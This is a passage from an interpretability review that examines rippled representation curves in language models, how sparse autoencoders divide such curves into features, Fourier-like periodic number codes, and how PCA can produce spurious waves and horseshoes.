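*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also reports logarithmic spacing for numbers, durations and distances, but the two models it examined performed at chance when comparing durations or distances. This failure is only weak evidence that the models do not use the curves, because it may be due to mixed units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes".

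Modell and colleagues also suggest a reason for the bends. When a curve winds through more dimensions, a linear map can compute more complicated functions of the value from it, such as the square or cube. A gentle arc allows little beyond the value itself. This explanation depends on what later layers use, not on how often words occur together.

### Interference that helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that overlap between features can be useful when the features are correlated, whereas standard toy models of superposition treat it as noise. They represented each passage of Wikipedia text as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words appear in it, and trained the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress the list and rebuild it. If a passage contains "December", interference raises the rebuilt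 value for "Christmas", which the passage is likely to contain too.

The network reconstructs "Beatles" very poorly when it is the only word in the input, but fairly well in real passages, where the band members' names strengthen its signal. In 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve the reconstruction. When those names appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppress the false signal.

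Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages, and their directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions form a circle. A linear decoder recovers the months from the compressed list with an R² of 0.98, so the circle does not depend on the ReLU to remove interference.

Whether the network learns a circle depends on its number of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, the network learned the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs and let the ReLU remove the negative interference. With 12, it made all the features perpendicular. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements based on correlations. An arrangement that filters out interference needs a total squared weight of about one per feature, whereas projecting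 onto the strongest m patterns needs a total of only m.

### Statistics and limited capacity

The statistical and limited-capacity explanations share most of their mathematics. Both derive Fourier modes from a similarity that depends only on distance. They are compatible, because the text can set the target similarity while the number of dimensions determines how many modes remain. Explaining the experiment with the deleted co-occurrences requires both.

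The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when dimensions are added. If capacity is the only reason for the curve, adding dimensions should eventually remove it. This happened in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, whose network was trained only to reconstruct its input. For embeddings trained to reproduce a co-occurrence table, extra dimensions add faster waves without removing the slow ones, so the curve remains even though the ringing disappears. Predicting what a wider network will do therefore requires knowing its training objective as well as its capacity.

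The accounts also differ on which waves should dominate and how regular the curve should be. The toy model of Gurnee and colleagues favours slow waves because its target has a single peak at zero distance. Text can favour other waves, as Bach's chords do, and can put kinks in the curve, as the world wars do. But the capacity account predicts that a representation will ring more strongly from one layer to the next as a model refines its estimate, which word counts don't obviously explain.

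Researchers disagree about whether feature geometry arises because it is useful. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the statistical account to categories and subcategories, and concludes that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". However, its theory covers only word embeddings and leaves the training of transformers as an open problem.

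A wave can come from the data without being very useful. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. How often each number token appears in text varies with the same periods. An LSTM, an older type of network, developed a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe on the LSTM's embeddings could not predict a number's remainder after division by 10 better than chance.

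### Quantities the model has to compute

The best evidence for ringing concerns the character count, and it is not clear that the statistical account applies to character counts. A co-occurrence table has a row for the word "March" but none for "42 characters into the line". Almost any token can appear at that point, so the model has to compute the count from the context. Karkada and colleagues cite the line-breaking study as a motivation for their theory, but they tested the theory on calendar words, years and US states. Storan and colleagues and Modell and colleagues do not test a character count either.

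Other measurements suggest that averages over text don't capture this kind of computation. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the attention from each token type to every other type. These averages predict how the mean vector for each token type changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. A predictor built from co-occurrence did worse. But the averages don't capture computation that depends on specific context, and some of the attention heads that deviate most from them track position.

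The character-count curve also seems to be absent from the input to the first layer. In Haiku, it takes shape over the first few layers. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds only a compressed line in the early layers and a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22. Its descriptions of layer 26 conflict. The main text mentions extra grooves that may be faster waves, while a caption describes the curve as dissipating. The count subspace affects the model's predictions more in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral is clear, so the model may not rely most on the clearest curve.

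Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* from *value-coding* features, a distinction that fits the character count better. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "December", is there, and its geometry comes from correlations. A value-coding feature is a number that the model needs for a calculation and stores in a form that a linear map can read. To separate the two, they trained networks on tasks in which no pair of inputs appeared more than once, so the networks had no correlations between inputs to learn from.

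One network added numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, and its embeddings still formed circles. Another learned spatial relations between US cities, such as "north-west of", and its embeddings contained a map. Keeping only the subspaces for these values left accuracy at about 94% on the addition task and 93% on the city task. Deleting those subspaces reduced accuracy to 3% and 22%, respectively.

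As in these two tasks, a linear probe can read Haiku's character count, and attention heads calculate with it. But neither task combined a long range, a noisy estimate and few dimensions as the character count does, so they do not show that value coding would produce the same ringing.

A broader statistical theory might still cover the character count. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats text as the output of a process with hidden states and derives the geometry that a network should learn to predict the next token. One could treat the character count as a hidden state that each token increases by its length and a newline resets to zero. Neighbouring counts would then lead to similar predictions, and this similarity could shape the curve as co-occurrence does for months. Finding out whether the resulting curve ripples would require doing the calculation.

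The simpler theory could already be tested on token lengths in Haiku's embedding matrix, where the averages for each length also lie on a rippled curve. Unlike character counts, tokens have co-occurrence counts. Averaging the normalised co-occurrence over all pairs of tokens with given lengths would show whether co-occurrence depends mainly on the difference in length. If it does not, the ripples in that curve need another explanation.

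## How sparse autoencoders divide a curve into decoder directions

Researchers often first find a curve through separate features that each cover part of it, such as the ten that respond to Haiku's character count. The activations themselves can vary smoothly, with no divisions between these parts. The divisions come at least partly from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose training objective favours many local features over a few that apply to the whole curve.

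### Why a sparsity penalty favours local features

An SAE can represent a circle with two axes, or it can spread many decoder directions around the circle and use those nearest to the input. The two axes require four features because activations cannot be negative, so each axis needs one feature for its positive direction and another for its negative direction.

To rebuild a point of length 1 at angle θ, the axes need activations of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which add up to 1.27 on average. With eight equally spaced directions, the two nearest a point can rebuild it, and the average total falls to 1.05. With 24 directions it is 1.006. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, but the penalty on the sum of the activations shrinks as directions are added. These idealised figures assume the encoder can find the right activations.

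Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The larger SAEs tiled the circle with features that were each active on a shorter arc, and reached a slightly lower loss. Adding features kept lowering the loss until there were dozens on the circle.

The reduction in total activation is larger on a rippled curve. In the five-number compass code, with vectors scaled to length 1, one axis for the constant and one for each wave would take nine features, because each of the four waves changes sign and so needs two. Five of the nine are active at almost every bearing, and their activations add up to 2.06 on average. If ten decoder directions are instead placed along the curve, 36° apart, a bearing that coincides with one of them needs a single activation of 1, and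 a bearing halfway between two needs 0.55 from each. The ten local features need about half the total activation, and their squared error is never more than 0.8% of the squared length. They give the lower loss unless the penalty has a very small weight.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider inputs of one fixed length that point in every direction of a d-dimensional subspace, and show that a dictionary of d perpendicular directions is not the best one if there is room for another direction. With a penalty of weight λ, the loss is lowest when each active coefficient is too low by λ. When all d coefficients are active, these shortfalls combine into an error of length λ√d. A decoder direction that pointed straight at the input would leave an error of only λ, so adding one lowers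 the loss for inputs near it.

The proof doesn't show that training will move away from the axes. The loss stays constant until an unused direction has rotated far enough to lower it, so an SAE that has learned the axes could stay there.

### How neighbouring features fill the gaps

Ten features can represent far more than ten values because the relative activations of two neighbouring features give a position between them. In the compass example, the bearing is halfway between two features if they are equally active, and otherwise closer to the stronger one. Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's ten features as approximate local coordinates on the count curve.

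This also explains the slight kinks in the rebuilt count curve. While only two features are active, the rebuilt vector stays in the plane that contains their decoder directions. As the value passes one of those directions, the neighbour on one side switches off and the one on the other side switches on, so the path turns into a new plane. If a third feature is weakly active there, as sometimes happens in Haiku, it can round off the corner.

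The number of directions affects both the quality of the reconstruction and the amount of visible ringing. For the idealised five-dimensional curve, the figures are:

| Directions on the curve | Similarity of neighbours | Lowest similarity | Squared length recovered halfway between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 99.2% |
| 20 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 99.96% |

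The last column applies when only the two nearest features are active. Ringing is again visible among ten directions but not among five, which are perpendicular.

Five perpendicular directions could rebuild any point on the curve if activations could be negative. At a point halfway between two of them, the exact coefficients are 0.65 for each of the two nearest directions, −0.25 for each of the next two and 0.20 for the last. A ReLU cannot output the negative coefficients, so an SAE benefits from having more directions than the curve has dimensions. These extra directions make the ringing visible. Going from five directions to ten removes most of the error, but going from ten to twenty gains very little.

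Haiku's ten features and roughly six dimensions are in the same range. The comparison is loose because the count runs along a line with two ends, and its features span more values at larger counts.

### One peak in the feature, several in the probe

Haiku's position features each have one main stretch of activity, while the linear probes for the same counts respond again at distant values. The compass code shows how both can be true of one curve. Suppose a probe and an SAE feature both measure how far the input extends along the decoder direction at 0°:

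| Bearing | Linear read-out | After ReLU | After subtracting 0.2, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 36° | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 72° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 144° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 180° | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The linear read-out reproduces a row of the similarity matrix, including the rebound at 180°. ReLU removes the trough but leaves the rebound, so a feature without an offset would have a second, smaller hump at 180°. An encoder offset of −0.2 removes that hump, leaving only the main one, which lies within 60° of the peak. Subtracting the curve's average from the input first would also work here, because the rebound would then rise only to zero.

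Gurnee and colleagues describe the encoder of each count feature as a linear probe followed by a ReLU or JumpReLU. A JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and passes larger values through unchanged, so it can remove a faint rebound from the tuning curve without shrinking the main peak. The threshold does not change the angles between decoder directions, so tuning curves with a single hump are compatible with strong ringing among those directions.

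### The 2023 toy model

Networks may also divide a continuous quantity into discrete units without any SAE. In a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked why this happens. A vision network could represent the orientation of a curve with one neuron whose activation gives the angle, or with two neurons for its sine and cosine. InceptionV1 instead divides the range among about ten curve detectors.

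Their toy model reuses the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. In the original experiments the features were independent. Here, a large number of them sit at equal spacing around a circle. Each training example has a random angle θ and a random magnitude m, and the feature at angle φ has the activation

x_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise.

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to resolve positions on the circle. If ℓ is 0.2 and the example's angle is 90°, the features between 72° and 108° are active. The feature at 90° has the full activation m, and the one at 99° has 0.71m. ℓ plays the same role as the width of the target peak in the derivation of ringing.

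Olah and Batson varied ℓ and looked at how the network arranged the features. They call the result "emergent discretization" and suggest that it may be what researchers mean when they talk about features. They describe the results as extremely preliminary and warn that the discretization at the smallest length scale may have occurred because training got stuck in a poor solution.

Gurnee and colleagues cite this note as the source of the prediction that feature manifolds would ripple. The note discusses discretisation but doesn't mention ripples. Olah comes closer to that prediction in a later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which proposes that a network may embed a manifold in a more complicated way than its basic shape requires, to keep nearby points distinguishable. Researchers who see a clean picture in the first few principal components may then be tempted to dismiss the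 rest as noise, although the remaining components may be essential to the geometry.

The 2024 note describes the earlier toy model as a preliminary investigation of this idea, which may be why Gurnee and colleagues cite the toy model. Michaud and colleagues cite the 2024 note when they mention ripples. Neither cited text derives an oscillating pattern of similarities.

### Can tiling crowd out rare features?

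If an SAE can always lower its loss by tiling a curve more finely, a few common curves might take up much of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues analyse this as a budget problem. Suppose concept i occurs in a fraction p_i of the inputs, and the SAE assigns n_i of its N features to that concept. The expected loss is then

Σᵢ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σᵢ n_i = N,

where L_i is the loss on concept i when it has n_i features. This assumes that every SAE feature serves just one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The paper acknowledges that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

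A concept that is simply present or absent needs only one feature. If all concepts were like this, the SAE would find the N most common ones. But the loss on a curve can keep falling as n_i, the number of features assigned to it, grows, so another feature for a common curve may lower the total loss more than the first feature for a rare concept.

To see when this matters, Michaud and colleagues adapt an earlier model of how networks allocate capacity. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept is proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of features the SAE assigns to that concept. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its total number of features, N. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β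 = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many features finds only about five times as many concepts.

A single curve can produce the effect. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold with a slowly falling loss, and each of the others needed only one feature. An SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the two exponents. To estimate β, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial spheres in several dimensions. When all the points were at distance 1 from the centre, the loss fell slowly, with β at about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 features on some spheres. When the distances varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned one feature for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying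 distances more realistic and regard this as probably the strongest argument against crowding out.

The encoder's limits are a likely explanation. On an ordinary circle or sphere, a ReLU feature with no offset is active for half of all directions. Only an offset can make it more selective, but the effect of a given offset depends on the input's length. With an offset of −0.5, a feature whose encoder row has length 1 responds to inputs of length 1 within 60° of its direction, to inputs of length 2 within 76°, and never to inputs of length 0.5. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi avoids this difficulty because it fixes the input length and assumes the best possible activations for every input, whether or not an encoder could compute them.

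Michaud and colleagues point out that ripples may change this result, but they don't test it. In the compass code with its average subtracted, a feature with no offset is active only within 60° of its peak, because the inner product is zero or negative at all other bearings. Doubling the length of the input doubles the activation without widening this range. An SAE could therefore tile such a curve even if its intensity varied, though only an experiment could show whether training finds this solution.

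The estimates of α are less reliable. In two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from Google's Gemma Scope collection, Michaud and colleagues ranked the features by how often they are active and fitted a power law. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own formula the slope is −(1+α), which would put α between −0.43 and −0.26. Crowding out could not occur in their model with a negative α. The frequencies of SAE features may also differ from those of the underlying concepts, so neither estimate of α is conclusive.

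### Looking for tightly packed directions

If an SAE tiles a curve finely, neighbouring decoder directions should be almost parallel. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs by computing each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these similarities are higher than they would be for random directions, but few are extremely high.

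Some of these SAEs have between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In one SAE with 262,000 features, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never activated in more than 250 million tokens. The pairs were therefore not sharing a curve. Many of the live features in these pairs respond to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold with these pairs before one feature in each died.

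In an SAE with 7,680 features trained on InceptionV1 activations, a substantial fraction of the decoder directions have a nearly parallel neighbour. This is consistent with the SAE covering a curve with closely spaced directions, but it could also mean that the SAE learned the same feature twice, which the sparsity penalty does little to prevent.

A search for nearly parallel pairs can miss coarser tilings. On the idealised five-dimensional curve, neighbouring directions reach a similarity of 0.97 only when about 36 of them tile the curve. With ten, the similarity is 0.65, which would not stand out in such a search. The results for Gemma are evidence against very fine tiling, but the SAE could still contain many families like the one in Haiku.

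### Dictionaries of three sizes in Haiku

Haiku's character count is a good test case for crowding out, because nearly every token has a count. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, such a common quantity should attract extra features first. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found position features with very similar tuning curves in each, all widening gradually towards larger counts. They conclude that this pathological behaviour does not occur here, and call this way of dividing the curve in some sense canonical.

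The character count has a fixed starting point, which may explain the similarity. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the first features and that the others follow from there. On a circle, a tiling could start anywhere and work equally well, so different training runs could settle on different tilings. Bhalla and colleagues expect manifolds to make SAE features unstable for this reason. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, repeated runs should agree less on circular quantities such as weekdays.

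The dictionaries contain some additional features, three of which are active at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One responds on lines of any width, another responds more strongly on long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. Researchers call this *feature splitting* because several features share a range that one could cover.

Here the features also split by line width, while the division by character count stays the same. This is evidence against an ever finer division of character count, but not against a growing number of features for combinations of character count and line width.

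### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues offer a general theory of how an SAE can represent a manifold. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, each inside its own low-dimensional subspace. An SAE *captures* a manifold if one fixed group of features rebuilds every point on it to within a chosen error. The group may contain no more features than the subspace has dimensions.

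They prove that an idealised sparse decoder captures a manifold if three conditions hold. The manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k of the decoder directions, all pairs of directions in the dictionary have cosine similarities smaller in size than 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is low. The theorem concerns the best choice of coefficients, which a trained encoder may not find.

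For a five-dimensional subspace, the limit on similarity is 1/9, or about 0.11. The similarities among the ten directions on the compass curve exceed this in magnitude, both between neighbours (0.65) and in the troughs (−0.25). The theorem therefore does not apply to a dictionary with clearly visible ringing among its position features.

The definition of capture is also strict for an SAE whose activations cannot be negative. Two of its features cover only a wedge of a plane, so they cannot rebuild a circle centred on zero unless an offset first moves the circle into the wedge. Without an offset, at least three features are needed, and the axes that Michaud and colleagues describe use four.

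An SAE that does not capture a manifold may tile it instead. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In *shattering*, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely separate sets of features. In *dilution*, the sets overlap substantially, but accounting for the whole manifold still takes too many features to count as capture.

They first tested the theory on 48 artificial manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 features on sparse mixtures of these manifolds, using TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features. Fewer features shattered the manifolds, and many more diluted them. How an SAE represents a curve therefore depends partly on the number of active features,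 which the researcher chooses.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text and allowing 64, 128 or 256 active features. They analyzed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of features that would be enough if the SAEs captured the manifold. They conclude that the SAEs dilute these manifolds.

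As features were added, the rebuilt manifolds approached the originals piece by piece, with each feature covering a local region. Goodfire's summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat at the other.

The tuning curves for calendar years are less tidy. Most of the SAEs learned some features that carry information about the decade and others that respond to the last digit, and so peak every ten years. Each last-digit feature is active on many separate stretches of the curve. These repeated peaks, like those of GPT-2's periodic position features, are not evidence of ringing.

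The shape of the pieces also depends on the type of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the weekday manifold and marked which feature responded most strongly to each. TopK SAEs divided the space mainly by angle, while SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty divided it along straight boundaries.

Haiku's ten count features look more orderly than this. They also don't meet the definition of capture, because there are ten of them for about six dimensions. However, only two or three are active at once, and together they rebuild the curve closely. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers selected features. Gurnee and colleagues required a smooth tuning curve, which excludes irregular features. Bhalla and colleagues selected features by how much variance they explained, regardless of their tuning curves.

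### How many directions a tiling needs

Dalili and Mahdavi also derive a lower bound on the number of decoder directions. Consider a concept whose vectors have length t and fill at least a patch of the sphere in a d-dimensional subspace. If an SAE may use at most k directions per input, with k smaller than d, and must come within a distance ε of every vector, it needs at least

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

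directions, where C does not depend on ε. With d = 5 and k = 1, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16. With k = 2, it multiplies it by about 2.8. Once k reaches d, five perpendicular directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction, provided that coefficients can be negative.

The two researchers argue that the sparsity penalty pushes SAEs towards k = 1, the case that requires the most directions. They trained five types of SAE with 256 directions each on a circle, a sphere and a helix, and the SAEs split each shape across tens to hundreds of nearly parallel directions. The researchers propose giving each feature a subspace instead of a single direction.

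The exponential form of the bound doesn't apply to the character count, because it requires the concept's vectors to fill a patch of the sphere. A curve in six dimensions doesn't fill one, however much it ripples, and neither does the helix in the demonstration. With one active feature at a time, the number of directions needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the error doubles the number.

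Allowing a second active feature further reduces the number of directions needed. On the idealised five-dimensional curve, ten directions keep the error below 9% of the vector's length if two neighbours can be active together. With only one active feature, the same accuracy would take about 50 directions.

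## Telling a periodic code from waves made by the analysis

Waves in a plot of activation vectors can have three causes. The model may encode a quantity with fixed periods, as it would if it stored the last digit of every number. It may represent a quantity without a period along a rippled curve, as Haiku does with the character count. Or PCA may produce the waves, as it does for almost any sequence of vectors that changes smoothly. The plots look alike in all three cases, but each cause supports a different conclusion about the model.

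### Numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10

The best evidence for fixed periods comes from arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of them right. Each number up to 520 is a single token, so they could put the embeddings in numerical order and measure how strongly each frequency occurs along the sequence. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The same periods appeared in the later layers' contributions to the scores for possible answers.

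All four periods divide 10 exactly, so these waves have the same values for 7, 17 and 27. They carry information about the last digit, while slower waves give the rough size of the number. To test this division, Zhou and colleagues removed waves from the outputs of the attention modules and multilayer perceptrons. Accuracy fell to 27% without the waves of period 10 or less, and to 6% without the slower ones.

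The kinds of error also fit this explanation. Removing slow waves from the perceptrons alone produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing fast waves from the attention modules alone produced errors smaller than 6. The same network, trained on addition with no earlier training on text, developed none of the fast waves and often missed the answer by one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as

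h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)),

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this nine-coordinate curve a generalised helix, and fitted it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's version of the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.2 with the helix, 8.3 with the real vector, 6.1 with nine principal components, and 3.1 with a nine-term polynomial. The polynomial is also a smooth curve with the same number of terms as the helix, but it raised the score less than half as much. On three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix,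 so the helix probably misses some of the structure in these vectors.

The evidence for the period of 100 is weaker than for the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about low frequencies, and they chose 100 partly because our number system is decimal. They fitted the helix to the numbers 0 to 99, so this period also equals the length of the range they studied. Almost any smooth code would show a strong wave with about one cycle over that range.

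A later study of Llama, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), used a longer range, with sums up to 398. For every whole-number period from 1 to 150, it trained one linear probe to predict the sine of the sum at that period and another to predict the cosine. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. Periods of 50 and 100 also scored highly, but a linear probe can read a slow wave from almost any smooth code. The score at 100 would be convincing evidence of a periodic code if probes for 90 and 110 scored much lower.

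If the title's claim is right, the periods in a model's code need not match the period of the quantity it represents. A model could use waves of period 10 to work out which month comes five months after October, even though the calendar has a period of 12.

### A strong wave can be unreadable

A strong wave in the embeddings does not guarantee that the model can read a last digit from them. All four people who wrote the 2024 addition paper also worked on *Convergent Evolution*, which names that paper among those that inferred too much from a frequency plot. The criticism does not apply to the experiments in which Zhou and colleagues removed waves and changed the model's answers.

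A simple construction in the paper shows that a code can contain waves of period 10 whether or not a classifier can read the last digit from it. The construction writes a number as n = 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and stores it as the single value r + Bm. The r part contributes waves of period 10 and its fractions, and these are equally strong whatever B is. If B is tiny, all numbers that end in 7 have nearly the same value, and a linear classifier can pick them out. If B is 1, then 38, 47 and 56 all have the value 11, and no classifier can tell their last digits apart.

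The same thing happened when the researchers changed the training text of a 300-million-parameter transformer. They replaced every number token with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. The waves at periods of 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed, but probes for the remainder after division fell to chance. With the original text, the probe for the last digit had scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The frequencies of the number tokens are therefore enough to produce the waves, but a readable last digit also depends on the contexts in which the numbers appear.

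### How a fixed period differs from a rippled curve

A code with fixed periods produces a different similarity matrix from a rippled curve. Suppose a model stored numbers using only waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, all equally strong. The cosine similarity would be 0.04 between neighbouring numbers and −0.33 between numbers five apart, and numbers ten apart would have identical vectors. The matrix would therefore have stripes as bright as its diagonal, spaced exactly ten columns apart throughout.

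In Haiku's character count, neighbouring counts are the most similar, the secondary humps are much lower than the diagonal, and the stripes spread apart at larger counts. None of this suggests a fixed period. The vectors for numbers in real models combine both patterns, because they also contain the straight line and the slower waves, but the stripes at multiples of ten should still be visible on top of the slow decline in similarity.

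### Why PCA finds waves in a smooth sequence

PCA can produce waves from data that contain neither fixed periods nor ringing. One example is a random walk in a space of many dimensions, where the vector at each position is the previous vector plus an independent random step. The walk drifts away from its starting point, and in suitable units, the squared distance between the vectors for positions x and y equals |x − y|.

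Let the positions run from 0 to L. Once PCA has subtracted the mean, the inner product of the vectors for x and y is −½|x − y| plus some terms that depend only on x or only on y. Let f(x) be the coordinate of position x along one principal component. These coordinates average to zero, so the extra terms contribute only a constant, and the eigenvector condition is

λ f(x) = −½ ∫₀ᴸ |x − y| f(y) dy + constant.

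Differentiating twice gives λ f″(x) = −f(x), so f must be a wave. The slope of f at either end is proportional to the integral of f over the whole range, which is zero, so the wave is flat at both ends. The solutions are

f_k(x) = cos(kπx/L), with λ_k = (L/kπ)² and k = 1, 2, 3, …

The waves made by the analysis have periods of 2L, L, 2L/3 and so on, where L is the length of the *window*, the range of positions that the researcher chose to analyse. The periods depend only on L. For a window of 150 positions, the first three are 300, 150 and 100. If the researcher analyses only the first 80 positions of the same sequence, they become 160, 80 and about 53.

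Plotting the first principal component of a random walk against the second gives an arch, usually called a *horseshoe*, and the third component makes it ripple. The first three components capture 83% of the variance and the first six capture 91%. For the averages for Haiku's character count, six components capture 95%, which is not much more than for a random walk, so that percentage alone is weak evidence for a special code.

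### Legislators, genes and brain recordings

Statisticians encountered this problem long before language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) traces it through archaeology, ecology and psychology. In one ecological survey of Belgium, the sites formed a horseshoe that largely followed altitude.

Their own data were the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between points, and gave little weight to differences between large distances. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

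To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues placed the members of one party at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1 and let similarity decay exponentially with distance. The first two coordinates are then approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

with periods of 1.71 and 0.98 times the length of the line. These are close to the 2 and 1 of the random walk, and they depend on the window in nearly the same way. If one keeps the rate of decay and studies only half of the line, the first period becomes 1.83 times the new length, so in absolute terms it shrinks by almost half.

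The order of the members along each horseshoe is real and broadly matches independent ratings of how liberal they are, but the bend has no political meaning. A horseshoe in a model's activations likewise shows that neighbouring values have similar vectors, but it is not evidence of a period.

Karkada and colleagues' theory of word embeddings also starts from exponential decay, and its waves for a quantity with two ends follow from the same kind of equation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* predicts that any two principal components trace a *Lissajous curve*, the path of a point whose two coordinates each follow a sine wave. Wikipedia embeddings show such curves, but this is weak evidence for the theory because many smooth sequences would give similar ones. The theory also predicted that the months would still form a circle without their co-occurrences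 with one another, which was a harder test.

In genetics, the waves misled people about population history. In many species, populations that live close together have similar gene frequencies because individuals mostly mate nearby. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues explain in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012) that this similarity creates periodic shapes in geographic maps of principal components, which can hide or mimic the traces of migrations. They built the expected local similarity into the statistical model so that the remaining components would describe other patterns.

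Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings over time. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on work by Maxwell Shinn, describes two common properties of such data that each make PCA return oscillations, even when the signal itself does not oscillate. One is smoothness, and the other is that many recordings contain the same brief signal at slightly different times. Dyer and Kording add that a related method, designed to find rotations in brain activity, has returned rotations for data that contain none.

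### The fitted period of 155 characters

Sinii and Balagansky's measurements in open models have to be read with caution, because the analysis itself can produce waves. They took the picture of a clock from research on addition, where there are good reasons to expect a fixed period, and applied it to the character count. For Llama-3.1-8B, the straight line they fitted to the angles of the average vectors has an R² of 0.983, which looks like strong evidence of a regular rotation.

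A horseshoe also passes this test. Suppose the two coordinates are cos(πx/L) and cos(2πx/L) with equal amplitudes. The angle starts at 45° and turns steadily in one direction through 270°, although neither the data nor the curve has an intrinsic period. A straight line fitted to these angles has an R² of 0.987 and gives a period of 1.13 windows, or about 170 characters for a window of 150. The table compares this calculated curve and an ideal circle with the four models. The total turn is the average step multiplied by the number of steps, 149.

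| Curve | Average step | Total turn | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal circle, one turn per window | 2.40° | 358° | 150 | 1.000 |
| Ideal horseshoe | 1.81° | 270° | 170 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 289° | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 283° | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 262° | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 271° | 177.1 | 0.894 |

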